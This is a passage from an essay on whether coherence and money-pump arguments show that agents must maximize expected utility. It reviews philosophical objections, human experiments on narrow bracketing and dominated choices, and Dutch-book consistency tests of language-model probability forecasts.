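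### Whether a series of choices can be irrational

Looking ahead doesn't help every agent. Hedden discusses an example from the philosopher Tom Dougherty about a patient awaiting surgery. A coin toss has already settled when she will have it, but she doesn't know the result. If the coin landed heads, she will have four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday. If it landed tails, she will have three painful hours, all on Thursday. A drug on Wednesday will erase any memory of Tuesday's surgery. She dislikes risk and cares only about future pain.

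On Monday she has either 300 or 180 minutes of pain ahead of her. A pill that alters Thursday's surgery would change these totals to 271 or 211. This adds a minute on average but makes the outcome less uncertain, so she takes it. On Wednesday any pain from Tuesday is in the past, and she has either 31 or 211 minutes ahead. A second pill would change this to 61 or 181, which has the same average but is less uncertain, so she takes it too. Without either pill, Thursday's surgery would have involved 60 or 180 minutes of pain. The two pills therefore give her an extra minute of pain however the coin landed, as she could have predicted on Monday.

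Hedden thinks this doesn't make her preferences irrational. He holds that what a person rationally ought to do at a given time depends on the decisions she can make at that time. She can decide about Monday's pill on Monday and Wednesday's pill on Wednesday, but if she can't bind herself in advance, she can never decide to refuse both. So she never made a wrong decision, and the series was never an option she could be wrong to choose. He adds that philosophers apply the opposite view unevenly. They often call circular preferences irrational because they lead to predictable losses, but they rarely say the same about changing one's mind, although the nobleman's change of mind also leads to a predictable loss.

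Many people will find this too lenient. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* gives the example of someone who trades a banana for an apple, then trades back and ends up worse off. Her behavior seems irrational, even though it is hard to say what rule she broke at either moment. Hedden could answer that she may have some other fault, such as a lack of self-control, which needn't be a fault in her preferences.

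Whoever is right, Hedden's objection applies only to choices made at different times. Tversky and Kahneman presented their two choices together, so people could have chosen "B with C" as a combination, and choosing "A with D" instead was a mistake by Hedden's standards too. The objection also does less to weaken a forecast about AI, because an engineer who wants a system to stop wasting money will try to fix it whether or not any one of its decisions counts as irrational.

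### Paying twice to move a switch

To reach expected utility, a coherence argument has to justify every axiom. Circular preferences break only one of them. *Independence* requires that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same chance of some third result should not reverse her preference. Yudkowsky tests it with a version of the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais:

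| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Choice 2 | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Most people prefer A in the first choice and B in the second. No utility function is consistent with both preferences. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, the first preference implies that u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million). The second implies that 0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million). Doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million), which contradicts the first inequality.

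Choice 2 is the same as a coin toss in which heads pays nothing and tails leads to choice 1. So Yudkowsky imagines a switch, currently set to A, that determines which option the agent will get on tails. Before the toss she faces choice 2, and she pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, she faces choice 1, and she pays another cent to move it back. She loses one cent on heads and two on tails compared with leaving the switch alone, so her plan is statewise dominated.

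The loss again depends on her not looking ahead. If she knows that she will move the switch back on tails, she can see that paying the first cent would gain her nothing, and decide not to pay it. She then gets A, which she liked less than B before the toss, but neither A nor B dominates the other. If she can commit to leaving the switch at B, she gets what she wanted at the start for a cent. In either case she violates the independence axiom without choosing a dominated combination.

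Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, raises a similar objection to *risk-weighted expected utility*, a theory that lets an agent give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. Under the *sure-thing principle*, which is related to independence, states where two options have the same result should make no difference to the choice between them. Briggs argues that agents who violate this principle can adopt a plan that is worse than another available plan in every state.

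The agent who squared her chances shows how this can happen. Suppose a coin toss pays her $100 on heads. On tails she gets either $40 or an even chance of $100 or nothing, depending on a switch that starts at $40. Before the toss she values the $40 setting at $55 and the gamble setting at $56.25, so she pays $1 to switch to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, the gamble is worth only $25 to her, so she pays another $1 to switch back. She finishes with $99 on heads or $38 on tails, when leaving the switch alone would have given her $100 or $40. Lara Buchak, who defends the theory, replies that such arguments don't show that its followers are irrational, though she accepts that they highlight some of its drawbacks.

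### Whether there are any coherence theorems

Johan Gustafsson constructs a money pump for each axiom, aimed at agents who look ahead. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley argues that even these pumps don't show that agents must maximize expected utility, because an agent can escape the pump for one axiom, completeness, without changing its preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley points out that some agents might do neither.

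Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If adding the dollar doesn't create a preference, the agent has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. Someone might try to exploit the gap by offering the agent the album in exchange for the egg and a dollar, and then offering back the egg alone in exchange for the album. The agent could accept both swaps, since it doesn't prefer what it gives up to what it gets, and end up a dollar poorer.

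But the agent's preferences don't force it to accept. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that has turned down the egg and the dollar will then refuse the egg without the dollar and keep the album. This policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it can predict its later choices. The agent avoids the dominated result even though no single utility function represents its preferences. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to such an agent.

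Much of the dispute that followed was about what "coherence theorem" means. Thornley counts something as a coherence theorem only if it states that any agent who cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. He finds that none of the theorems usually cited states this. The best-known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that agents who satisfy its axioms can be represented as expected-utility maximizers, and doesn't mention dominated strategies. A review of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, answering readers' comments on that essay, denies that this is the main coherence theorem and points out that Yudkowsky never mentions it. Some of Thornley's critics use "coherence theorem" for any result that connects avoiding some kind of loss with some kind of consistency, and such theorems do exist. The complete class theorem, which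 Yudkowsky names as the real argument for expected utility, does concern dominated strategies. Thornley replies that it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

A more substantial reply is that Thornley's agent may look from the outside as if its preferences are complete. Once it has turned down many options and remembered them all, its policy will fix most of its later choices, and an observer may be able to describe those choices with one utility function. This is a fair point about long-lived agents, but it doesn't show that all the gaps in an agent's preferences would close, or that every agent would end up with the utility function it would have had without the gaps.

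Elga's argument about plans is also a problem for the policy. If the agent cares only about eggs, albums and dollars, it is hard to see why an option it turned down earlier should affect what it chooses now. Someone who defends the policy as a standard of rationality needs to answer this objection, but someone who predicts that AIs will follow the policy may not, because an engineer could build it in.

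### An undominated refusal that maximizes nothing

*Let's look for coherence theorems* tests the claim by looking for an undominated strategy that doesn't maximize expected utility. In its counterexample, a player can pass and receive 0, or play and pick any whole number. If she plays, she gets −1 if her number matches a hidden one and +1 if it doesn't. Passing is not dominated, because any number she picks might be the hidden one.

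Passing also maximizes expected utility for nobody. Let a be the utility she gains by moving from 0 to +1, and b the utility she loses by moving from 0 to −1. If she picks a number that has probability q of being the hidden one, her expected gain from playing is

(1 − q) × a − q × b = a − q × (a + b).

This is positive if q is less than a/(a + b). There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to 1, so for any positive limit, some numbers have a probability below it. Therefore, whatever her utilities and probabilities, she would do better to pick some number than to pass.

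The counterexample depends on there being infinitely many numbers. Suppose there are only a million, all equally likely. Passing then maximizes expected utility if she minds a loss at least 999,999 times as much as she values a gain. Like the woman who refused a hundred bets, she would be making a choice that some utility function justifies, but hardly anyone has such a utility function. The more numbers there are, the larger this ratio has to be, and with infinitely many numbers no finite ratio is large enough.

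One commenter correctly objected that "not dominated" is too generous a test, since an agent can pass it while turning down every good bet merely because losing is possible. But a stricter test would require us to know which bets are good, and that depends on their odds and how much the agent minds losing. The argument can't assume this information, because it is meant to establish that she has consistent probabilities and utilities.

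### Pressure toward coherence

The opposite worry is that expected utility maximization may be too easy a condition to satisfy. Rohin Shah and others have pointed out that any behavior maximizes some utility function. A creature twitching on the ground could have a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. If so, we can't predict anything about what an AI system will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility.

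Grace replies that coherence arguments can make some kinds of behavior more likely without ruling out any. Coherence depends on whether an agent's choices fit its actual preferences, which an outside observer may not be able to see. She compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree on whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically, but only the second couple has a conflict that is likely to make their car move.

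Grace also describes an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at first, for a membership without mornings. We could invent a utility function that assigns a high value to this exact sequence. But if the program has something like preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently in different comparisons, then it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a competing program that doesn't waste the dollar may replace it. Grace thinks such changes would usually make an agent pursue its goals more consistently and forcefully.

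She calls this a force, not a guarantee. Nobody knows how strong it is, and she notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. A program that loses a dollar in this way could adopt consistent weights, but it could also compare whole memberships before buying, follow a policy like Thornley's, or stop accepting upgrades. Any of these would prevent the loss, but only the first requires the program to change how it values things. A forecast that advanced AI will maximize expected utility therefore needs evidence about which remedy its makers or its training will favor, as well as evidence that it will avoid dominated results.

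### Matching the conclusion to the result

In the table, "the conditions" are that one agent with stable ends made the choices deliberately, could have foreseen and chosen a better, undominated combination, and lost something it cares about. If the dominance is only stochastic, the critic must add the condition that the agent cares only about its chances of each total.

| Result | What else we know | What we may conclude |
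|---|---|---|
| Dominated | One of the conditions fails | Nothing yet about the agent's rationality |
| Dominated | The conditions hold | Either its preferences or its way of choosing is at fault |
| Dominated | It avoids the loss when it sees the combinations together | It bracketed narrowly, and its preferences may be fine |
| Dominated | It still accepts the loss when it sees the combinations together | Its preferences need to change, though the loss doesn't show how |
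| Dominated through choices at different times | It looked ahead but could not bind itself | Its preferences are costly; whether they are irrational is disputed |
| A possible dominated result for anyone who breaks a particular axiom | Looking ahead, planning and refusing offers would not prevent it | There is a case for that axiom, but not for the others |
| Merely suboptimal | We know its aims or its assigned objective | It did worse by that standard, and we can measure by how much |
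| Merely suboptimal by a standard we have guessed | We don't know its aims | Our guess and its choices don't match, and either could be wrong |
| Not dominated | Nothing else | We can't infer that it maximizes expected utility |

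## Which kind of result the human evidence shows

Most of the people Tversky and Kahneman questioned chose A with D, which offers the same chances as B with C but ten cents less. With large imaginary amounts 73 percent chose it, and with small real amounts 60 percent did. Ellis and Freeman recount that everyone preferred B with C when Tversky and Kahneman offered the two totals as a single choice. So these people gave up money and got nothing in return, apparently because they faced two choices instead of one. Later experiments have found the same mistake, but less often when the money is real.

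### The laboratory experiment

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the problem with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. A day in advance, they told everyone to expect £22 for coming and possible gains or losses on top, so that participants might already think of the £22 as their own. Each person then saw one of four versions:

| Version | People | A with C | A with D | B with C | B with D |
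|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices, real money | 53 | 21% | 28% | 11% | 40% |
| Two choices, imaginary money | 44 | 16% | 34% | 9% | 41% |
| Two choices, imaginary money, amounts 100 times larger | 48 | 15% | 54% | 8% | 23% |
| One choice among the four totals, real money | 45 | 11% | 0% | 38% | 51% |

When people made the two choices separately for real money, 28 percent chose A with D, the dominated combination. Nobody chose it when the combined totals were shown. Showing the totals raised the share choosing B with C by 27 percentage points, about what we would expect if the people who chose A with D had simply noticed that B with C paid ten pence more. Using real rather than hypothetical money made no significant difference to the rate of dominated choices, but multiplying the hypothetical amounts by a hundred raised it significantly, from 34 to 54 percent.

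These participants chose a stochastically dominated combination because of narrow bracketing, since the mistake disappeared when they saw the totals. This conclusion would be hard to overturn, because coin flips settled the gambles and a participant could hardly have had other income that depended on them. The rate is less certain, because 28 percent of 53 people is only 15. But Ellis and Freeman cite another replication with real money, by Koch and Nafziger in 2019, in which 68 percent of people avoided A with D and 32 percent chose it, much closer to Rabin and Weizsäcker's figure than to the original 60 percent.

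### Four problems in a national survey

Rabin and Weizsäcker also put four problems to a representative sample of Americans. The analysis covers 1,130 people, who chose between imaginary amounts and were told to act as if all their results would count. In the table, two amounts separated by "or" are equally likely unless the table lists other chances.

| First choice | Second choice | Dominated total | Total from the reverse choices | Chose the dominated total: separately | Jointly |
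|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure $240, or gamble: 25% $1,000, 75% $0 | Sure −$750, or gamble: 75% −$1,000, 25% $0 | 25% $240, 75% −$760 | 25% $250, 75% −$750 | 66% | 6% |
| Sure $0, or gamble: −$500 or $600 | Sure −$500, or gamble: −$1,000 or $0 | −$1,000 or $0 | −$1,000 or $100 | 50% | 29% |
| Sure $1,500, or gamble: $1,000 or $2,100 | Sure −$500, or gamble: −$1,000 or $0 | $500 or $1,500 | $500 or $1,600 | 50% | Not tried |
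| Sure $850, or gamble: $100 or $1,600 | Sure −$650, or gamble: −$1,550 or $100 | −$700 or $950 | −$550 or $950 | 40% | 3% |

In every problem, people reached the dominated total by taking the sure amount in the first choice and the gamble in the second. The joint version nearly eliminated this combination in the problems with sure gains of $240 and $850, so narrow bracketing explains most of the mistakes there. In the problem with the sure $1,500, half the participants chose a dominated combination, but Rabin and Weizsäcker didn't offer a joint version that could confirm the cause.

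In the problem with the sure $0, even with all four totals in view, 29 percent chose an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even over an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. The rate was 38 percent among people who answered only this question and 24 percent among those who also answered others. Narrow bracketing can't explain these choices, because the totals had already been added up, so separate presentation can account for only about 21 of the 50 percentage points in this problem. People may have been careless about imaginary money, but they were just as free to be careless in the two joint versions where only 6 and 3 percent chose the dominated option. Rabin and Weizsäcker tentatively suggest that the dominated total may look simpler because it contains a zero, or that a $1,000 loss may look worse beside a $100 gain.

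Showing the two choices side by side did little to make people combine them. When Rabin and Weizsäcker put the choices on different screens with other tasks in between, the share of people choosing dominated combinations fell from 53 to 44 percent in the problem with the sure $0 and rose from 36 to 43 percent in the one with the sure $850. Mathematical skill also made little difference. People who solved three test problems chose dominated combinations 9 percent less often, which was not statistically significant.

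### How many people bracket narrowly

People can bracket narrowly without choosing a dominated combination, so the share who choose one isn't a measure of how common narrow bracketing is. If they consider each choice by itself, a very cautious person will take A with C and a keen gambler will take B with D, and neither combination is dominated. To estimate how common narrow bracketing was in the survey, Rabin and Weizsäcker therefore had to estimate people's attitudes to risk at the same time.

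Their model assumes that everyone has the same utility function and is more likely to choose better options. Narrow bracketers apply the function to each choice separately, and broad bracketers apply it to the totals. In the best fit, about 89 percent of decisions are narrowly bracketed, with a standard error of 5 points. The option the model rates most likely is the one chosen in 63 percent of cases if everyone is treated as a narrow bracketer, but in 49 percent if everyone is treated as a broad bracketer, which is only a little better than the 45 percent expected from random guessing.

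The estimates for men and women show why the model is needed. It classifies 21 percent of men and no women as broad bracketers, yet the two groups chose dominated combinations about equally often. The men were also more willing to gamble on losses, so those who bracketed narrowly were more likely than the women to choose a dominated combination.

The obvious weakness of the 89 percent figure is that it assumes everyone has the same utility function. Rabin and Weizsäcker therefore also calculate a limit that doesn't require this assumption. Two randomly assigned groups faced the same pair of problems, but one group saw the totals only for the first problem and the other only for the second. If everyone bracketed broadly, this difference wouldn't matter, and each combination of choices would be about equally popular in both groups. Broad bracketers can therefore account for no more than the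 smaller of the two groups' shares for each undominated combination. These smaller shares add up to 33 percent, so broad bracketers could have made at most a third of the choices, however much their tastes differ. This claim is weaker but safer than the 89 percent figure, and it doesn't show that everyone else bracketed narrowly.

### Experiments that narrow bracketing could fail

No answer to Tversky and Kahneman's problem could show that someone is *not* a narrow bracketer, because some taste for risk would explain any choice between A and B and any choice between C and D. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* describes three experiments that avoid this difficulty. Participants made five decisions, some of which had two parts, and their payment depended on their total from one randomly selected decision. The same set of options might appear alone in one decision and as part of another. A narrow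 bracketer should choose the same thing each time, so anyone who doesn't is not a narrow bracketer. A broad bracketer may choose differently from the same options, but her totals have to be consistent across decisions.

A broad bracketer must also never end up with less of both goods than she could have had. Suppose someone can divide $18 between Ann and Bob, and can also give out 12 tokens that are each worth $1 to Ann or $2 to Bob. If she divides the money and the tokens separately, so that Ann and Bob gain equally from each, they receive $9 each from the money and $8 each from the tokens, or $17 each in total. If she had given Ann all the money and 2 tokens, and Bob the other 10 tokens, they would have received $20 each. Whether she is fair-minded or favors one of them, she has no reason to prefer $17 each.

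The experiments raise the issue in three settings:

- In the *risk* experiment, the two goods were assets that paid out in different states, each with a probability of one half. Someone with less of both assets than she could have had was poorer in either state, so her combination was statewise dominated.
- In the *social* experiment, the goods were payments to two strangers. Leaving both with less is dominated by dimension, for anyone who wants more for each of them.
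- In the *shopping* experiment, Ellis and Freeman set the cash value of each bundle, so they knew what participants were supposed to maximize and could measure the shortfall directly. Narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less than broad bracketers from the two-part decisions.

Ellis and Freeman report that, depending on the experiment, 40 to 43 percent of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing and 0 to 16 percent made choices consistent with broad bracketing. Many people fit neither pattern exactly. Ellis and Freeman then looked for the model that best described each person, allowing for errors and favoring models that rule out more behavior. On this measure, 74 percent were narrow bracketers, 13 percent broad bracketers and 6 percent in between. The share of broad bracketers is close to Rabin and Weizsäcker's 11 percent, although the methods were very different.

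The social experiment shows that one part of a decision can look unfair even when the overall result is equal. In one part, participants had $16 to divide between the two strangers. Those whom Ellis and Freeman classified as broad bracketers gave $14 to the first stranger and $2 to the second. In the other part, they gave $0 to the first and $12 to the second, so each stranger received $14 in total. The narrow bracketers split the $16 almost equally.

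A participant could defend narrow bracketing in the social experiment by saying that she wanted to be fair in each part, not just overall. This defence doesn't work in the shopping experiment, where only the total earned money. Lack of information also can't explain all the mistakes. In online follow-ups, a reminder to look at both parts led more people to do so but had little effect on how many bracketed broadly. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen all the information they needed to bracket broadly.

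### The same work at two prices

Fallucchi and Kaufmann hired workers online to decode sequences of letters into numbers and asked how much extra pay each would need to do 30 sequences instead of 15. One group saw the totals, such as 15 sequences for $6 or 30 for some larger amount. Another group read that it had to do 15 sequences for $2 and could choose between no extra sequences for an extra $4 and 15 extra sequences for a larger amount. The options were the same, and workers could see this just by adding 15 to 15 and $2 to $4. But in one version of the choice, workers who saw the totals wanted an average of $2.88 for the additional work, while the others wanted $2.07.

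A third group had no required sequences and wanted $2.31 to do 15. People who already had to do 15 asked for a similar amount to do 15 more, which suggests that they priced the extra work as though it were all they would do.

None of this shows that anyone chose a dominated combination. A worker who did 15 more sequences for $2.10 had more money and less free time, and whether that was a bad deal depends on how tedious she finds decoding. The criticism would be stronger if she priced the same work at $2.07 in one choice and $2.88 in another. An employer could then pay her $2.10 to take on the sequences and charge her $2.80 to be excused from them, leaving her with the same work as before and 70 cents less.

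Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove in *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* that we can distinguish narrow from broad bracketing if and only if there is some bundle that a person would pay more for in one choice than in another. A trader can then get a narrow bracketer to buy the bundle at the high price and sell it at the low one, in two simultaneous choices. If the trade succeeds, the narrow bracketer ends up with a dominated combination.

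### Credit-card repayments

Borrowers can lose money in a similar way with real debts. Suppose a woman owes £2,000 on a card that charges 30 percent a year and £2,000 on another that charges 20 percent. She has £400 to pay this month, and each card requires at least £50. If she pays £200 to each, she will have the same cash left today as if she had paid £350 to the more expensive card and £50 to the other, but she will owe about £15 more after a year.

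In *How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?*, Gathergood and colleagues (2019) used linked British records to study how people with several credit cards repay them. Cardholders tended to divide their repayments in proportion to what they owed on each card, which the paper calls *balance matching*, rather than direct them to the card with the higher interest rate. They did no better when more money was at stake, which counts against the idea that people notice the loss but don't think it worth the trouble to avoid.

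This is a dominated result, and a more secure one than A with D, because it doesn't depend on chance. The cardholder gave up money for nothing, whatever her patience or attitude to risk. The records show less clearly why she did so. Someone who pays a tenth of every bill matches her payments to her balances without comparing the cards, so she is bracketing narrowly. But someone else might consider the cards together and use a bad rule, adding up her debts, deciding how much to pay in total, and then dividing it in proportion to the balances because that seems sensible.

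The verdict would change if moving the repayment had some other disadvantage for her. She might need to keep credit available on the cheaper card for an expected bill, or a promotional rate on one card might be about to end. If she didn't know the interest rates, she still lost money, but because she was poorly informed. None of these explanations fits very well with a habit of matching repayments to balances, though any of them might be true of a particular cardholder.

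### Taxi drivers and daily targets

In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) compared hours worked with hourly earnings in three sets of trip records from drivers who could decide each day when to stop. In most of their estimates, drivers worked less on days when they earned more per hour. The researchers' explanation was that drivers aim for a certain income each day and go home once they reach it. They estimated that drivers could have earned about 5 percent more by spreading the same total hours evenly over their days.

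A fixed schedule would have earned the drivers more money for the same hours on average, but this isn't dominance by dimension, because the drivers didn't know in advance which days would be busy. Suppose a driver earns either $20 or $30 an hour, with equal chances each day, and stops at $240. She works 12 hours on slow days and 8 on busy days. A fixed 10-hour day would bring in an average of $250 for the same average hours. Over two slow days in a row, though, the target gives her $480 for 24 hours and the fixed schedule gives her $400 for 20, so neither dominates the other.

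Over a longer period, the case against the target becomes much stronger. Suppose she works 250 days a year and considers a fixed day of 9.8 hours. She will earn at least as much as with the target, and work fewer hours, if between 113 and 137 of the days are slow. That happens in about 89 percent of years. In the rest, she earns less or works more. So the target is not dominated, but she would need an unusual reason to choose it over the fixed schedule, such as needing $240 every evening to pay off a lender.

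Farber (2005) questioned this evidence in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* Camerer and colleagues had calculated hourly earnings by dividing a day's income by its hours. If a driver took in $240 in 10 hours but is recorded as working 12, his hours look too long and his hourly earnings too low. Enough such errors can make it seem that drivers work longer when pay is low, even if they don't. Camerer and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by using other drivers' earnings on the same day to estimate what each driver could expect. But Farber, using a different set of trip records, found that drivers' decisions to stop depended mainly on how long they had worked rather than how much they had earned.

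Farber (2015), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, used far more data and found that New York drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more. If this is right, most drivers were not losing the 5 percent. So the argument that such a target leads to the poor result is good, but it is doubtful how many drivers have one.

### Investors who check too often

Benartzi and Thaler (1995), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, asked why investors hold so many bonds when shares have historically earned much more. An ordinary dislike of risk seems too weak to explain this. They suggested that investors dislike losses more than they like equal gains and judge their investments over short periods. Shares often lose money over a month but much less often over twenty years, so an investor who judges them month by month will find them less attractive.

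Benartzi and Thaler tested the idea with historical US returns and Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of people's attitudes to gains and losses. On these assumptions, shares and bonds would be about equally attractive to an investor who evaluated them roughly once a year. A year seems plausible, since people file taxes and receive many reports annually. But Benartzi and Thaler inferred this interval from market returns and an assumed utility function, without observing how often particular investors checked their results.

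Experiments provide more direct evidence. In a 1997 study by Gneezy and Potters, which Ellis and Freeman cite, the way a choice was presented changed how much risk people took. People invested less in a risky asset when they decided and saw returns one period at a time than when they decided for three periods in advance.

Investors got something in return for what they gave up in both cases. Bonds can do better than shares, even over many years, so investors who hold bonds give up expected return in exchange for less risk. An analyst may think this is a bad trade, and the investor might agree if she saw the range of results she could expect at retirement. But we can call it a mistake only if we know which way of presenting the choice reflects what she wants. If she dreads the monthly statements and can't stop herself from reading them, a small holding of shares may suit her well. Background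 risk that is independent of share prices could in principle make refusing shares dominated, as it did with small bets, but a recession can reduce an investor's wages and share prices together.

### Sorting the findings

| Finding | Kind of result | Likely cause | What could overturn the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with D, in the laboratory and survey | Stochastically dominated | Narrow bracketing | A reason to care about the draws apart from the money |
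| Survey problem with the sure $0 | Stochastically dominated | Partly narrow bracketing, partly unknown | Evidence that people misread the totals |
| Ellis and Freeman's risk and social experiments | Dominated if both goods fall short | Mostly narrow bracketing | In the social experiment, a wish to be fair in each part |
| Ellis and Freeman's shopping experiment | Below the best for an assigned objective | Mostly narrow bracketing | Little, since only total earnings counted |
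| Extra decoding work | Not shown to be dominated | Narrow bracketing of work and pay | Nothing to overturn unless one person accepts both prices |
| Credit-card repayments | Dominated | Narrow bracketing or a bad rule for dividing payments | A need for credit on one card, or a change in its rate |
| Taxi drivers with income targets | Suboptimal, and close to dominated over a year | Judging each day separately | Farber's evidence that most drivers don't stop at a target |
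| Investors with few shares | Merely suboptimal, if a mistake at all | Judging returns over short periods | Learning that the investor wants less risk |

### How often dominance arises outside the laboratory

The percentage of people who choose a dominated combination in these experiments depends heavily on the amounts the researchers chose. Suppose Tversky and Kahneman had offered a sure gain of $2.60 instead of $2.40. A with D would then have paid $2.60 or −$7.40, while B with C would still have paid $2.50 or −$7.50. Anyone who took the $2.40 would presumably take the $2.60 as well. She would be bracketing just as narrowly, but her combination would now dominate the alternative. If the sure gain were only $1, A with D would be $1.50 worse than B with C, but fewer people would choose A. For many people to choose a dominated combination, the sure gain has to be slightly less than $2.50.

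Rabin and Weizsäcker say they did not investigate how often such situations arise naturally, or whether businesses would want to create them and be able to. They argue that experiments probably underestimate how often people bracket narrowly, because people outside the lab rarely see two related choices on one sheet of paper. That is plausible, but narrow bracketing could be common and dominated results still rare, because a dominated result also requires different rates of exchange and a way to shift some of the trade.

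Some people pass up such a shift even when it is available. Suppose an experiment offers $20 today or $22 in a month. Someone who needs cash now could choose the $22 and borrow $20 elsewhere at a lower rate. She would have the same money today and some left over next month. Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing*, found evidence that participants do not take advantage of differences between experimental and market interest rates, even when researchers make it easy. Taking the $20 is dominated only for someone who could have borrowed on those terms, which many people can't do.

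The credit-card records are better evidence about ordinary life, because no researcher set the interest rates to produce a mistake. But they cover only people who owe money on several cards, whose repayments are unusually easy to compare because one pound of debt is much like another. To find out how common dominated results are among other choices, researchers would need to know which combinations people could have had as well as what they chose, and shop receipts and bank statements usually record only the choices.

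## Which kind of result the AI evidence shows

Suppose a language model says a bill has a 60 percent chance of passing and, in a separate conversation, a 50 percent chance of failing. These answers are inconsistent because they add up to more than 100 percent. If the model would also bet at those odds, someone could sell it one ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes and another that pays $1 if it fails, collecting $1.10 and paying out only $1. Buying both tickets is statewise dominated by buying neither. The model loses nothing if nobody sells it any tickets.

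Researchers have recorded many inconsistent answers from AI systems and have shown that a trader could build dominated combinations from some of them. They have recorded very few cases where a system actually ended up with a dominated result. Discussions of AI systems often fail to distinguish between these findings.

### Forecasts treated as prices

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, calculate how much a trader could be sure of earning from answers like these. They treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market maker, which adjusts each price as the trader bets. With a subsidy of $1, a trader who moves the probability of something true from p to p′ earns ln(p′) − ln(p) dollars. In the bill example, he would move 60 percent down to about 55 and 50 percent down to about 45, and earn about a cent whether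 or not the bill passed. If a model gives an event the probability p and its negation the probability q, the most he can guarantee is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This is zero when p and q add up to 1, and it grows faster near certainty. For example, answers of 89 percent and 1 percent miss 100 percent by 10 points, as the answers about the bill do, but they are worth almost 6 cents.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the trader can guarantee a profit of at least a cent. They applied ten kinds of check to eight models from 2024, asking each question in a separate query. OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58 percent of the negation checks based on prediction-market questions and 52 percent of those based on news articles. When the second question only paraphrased the first, it failed 56 and 53 percent. Much of its failure on negation may therefore have come from randomness or sensitivity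 to wording, rather than from difficulty recognizing that the two probabilities must add up to 100 percent.

In a later study, *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model sixty days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. Four basic ranges, taken singly or combined, give 14 possible questions, and they asked each one in a separate session.

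A model once gave a 40 percent chance to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 38.33 percent to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67 percent to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their chances add up to only 78.33 percent. If each ticket pays $1, a trader could buy tickets on the two narrow ranges for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a ticket on the wide range for 81.67 cents. The payouts would cancel, leaving him 3.34 cents on three tickets, or 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

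To find the best set of bets for all the answers at once, Andrews and Sarkar solve

max over b of [min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the trader's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against it. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The formula finds the set of bets with the best worst-case outcome for the trader. The trader's guaranteed profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being consistent. If the trader can guarantee 2 cents per dollar staked, the model could have removed the inconsistency by changing each probability by at most 2 percentage points.

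GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released in August 2025, was the most consistent of the fifteen. A trader could guarantee an average of 0.2 cents per dollar from its answers, and at least a cent on 6 of the 100 combinations of stock and date. Rounding could account for no more than 0.005 cents. Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent, would have lost about 20 cents per dollar. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate.

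Random variation explains little of this for GPT-OSS-120B, because 95 percent of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt mattered more. Its answers became less consistent when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, and the worst such remark increased the trader's profit about tenfold. But when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one query, the model's forecasts were almost entirely consistent.

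### What the arbitrage figures measure

The answers about the bill cost the model 10 cents if it buys both tickets. Andrews and Sarkar's measure puts the loss at 5 cents per dollar staked, and in Paleka and colleagues' market it is about one cent. All three figures are correct, but we have to convert results from different studies before comparing them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) avoids this problem by checking only whether a Dutch book exists, since we can make the loss as large as we like by multiplying every stake by the same number.

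*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers forecasts that change over time. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 50 percent today, but its forecasts after tomorrow's weather report will average 60 percent. The two differ by 10 points. If D is this difference, written as a fraction, the largest share of its wealth that a series of bets can be certain to take is

D/(1 + D),

which here is about 9 percent. The bets take place at different times, so Hedden's objection that nobody ever chose the whole series applies to them.

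The paper also points out that such a loss doesn't show that either forecast is inaccurate. Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150 percent tomorrow could answer all of Andrews and Sarkar's questions without incurring such a loss.

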